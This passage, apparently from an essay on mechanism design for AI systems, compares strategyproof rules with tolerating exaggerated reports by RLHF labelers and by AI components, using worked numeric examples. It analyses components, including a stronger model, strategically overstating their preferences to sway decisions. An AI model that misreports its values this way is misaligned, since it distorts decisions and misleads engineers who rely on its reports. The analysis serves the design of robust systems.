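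A designer who cannot use payments or read the components' values has to compare the loss from a strategyproof rule with the likely loss from exaggeration. Suppose ten components choose among three actions. One component values left at 1, the other nine value right at 1, and every other value is 0. If all ten report truthfully, summing their reports selects right, for a total value of 9. If the lone component exaggerates without limit, left wins and the total is 1. A random dictatorship averages 8.2, because it selects right nine times in ten. If the lone component exaggerates in a fraction *p* of decisions, summing averages 9 − 8*p*, which is better than the random dictatorship only when *p* is below one-tenth.

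With reports capped at 1, left can never get more than 1 point against 9 for right, and the sum loses nothing. A cap works well when many components oppose the exaggerator and have room to respond. It fails against false reports that are no larger than truthful ones, such as that of the labeler who pretended to care about feature 3.

In some systems, unlimited exaggeration has the same average effect as a strategyproof rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, a labeler always gains by overstating the strength of their preferences. In their model, a labeler who prefers one response by 1 unit chooses it 73 per cent of the time, and one who pretends to prefer it by 3 units chooses it 95 per cent of the time. If every labeler exaggerates without limit, each always chooses the response they prefer. If each labeler also has the same weight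 on every question, and the system is used on the same mix of questions it was trained on, its average effect on each person is the same as under a random dictatorship, which is strategyproof. Switching to a random dictatorship would then be no improvement on letting everyone exaggerate fully, though it would prevent the labelers who exaggerate most from gaining an advantage over the rest.

Tolerating exaggeration is riskier when the components differ in their ability to exaggerate, for instance if one is a larger model or has trained for longer. It is also riskier when people use the reports for something besides the decision. A's and B's capped reports would mislead an engineer who used them to judge how much each objective had at stake, even when the decision was correct.
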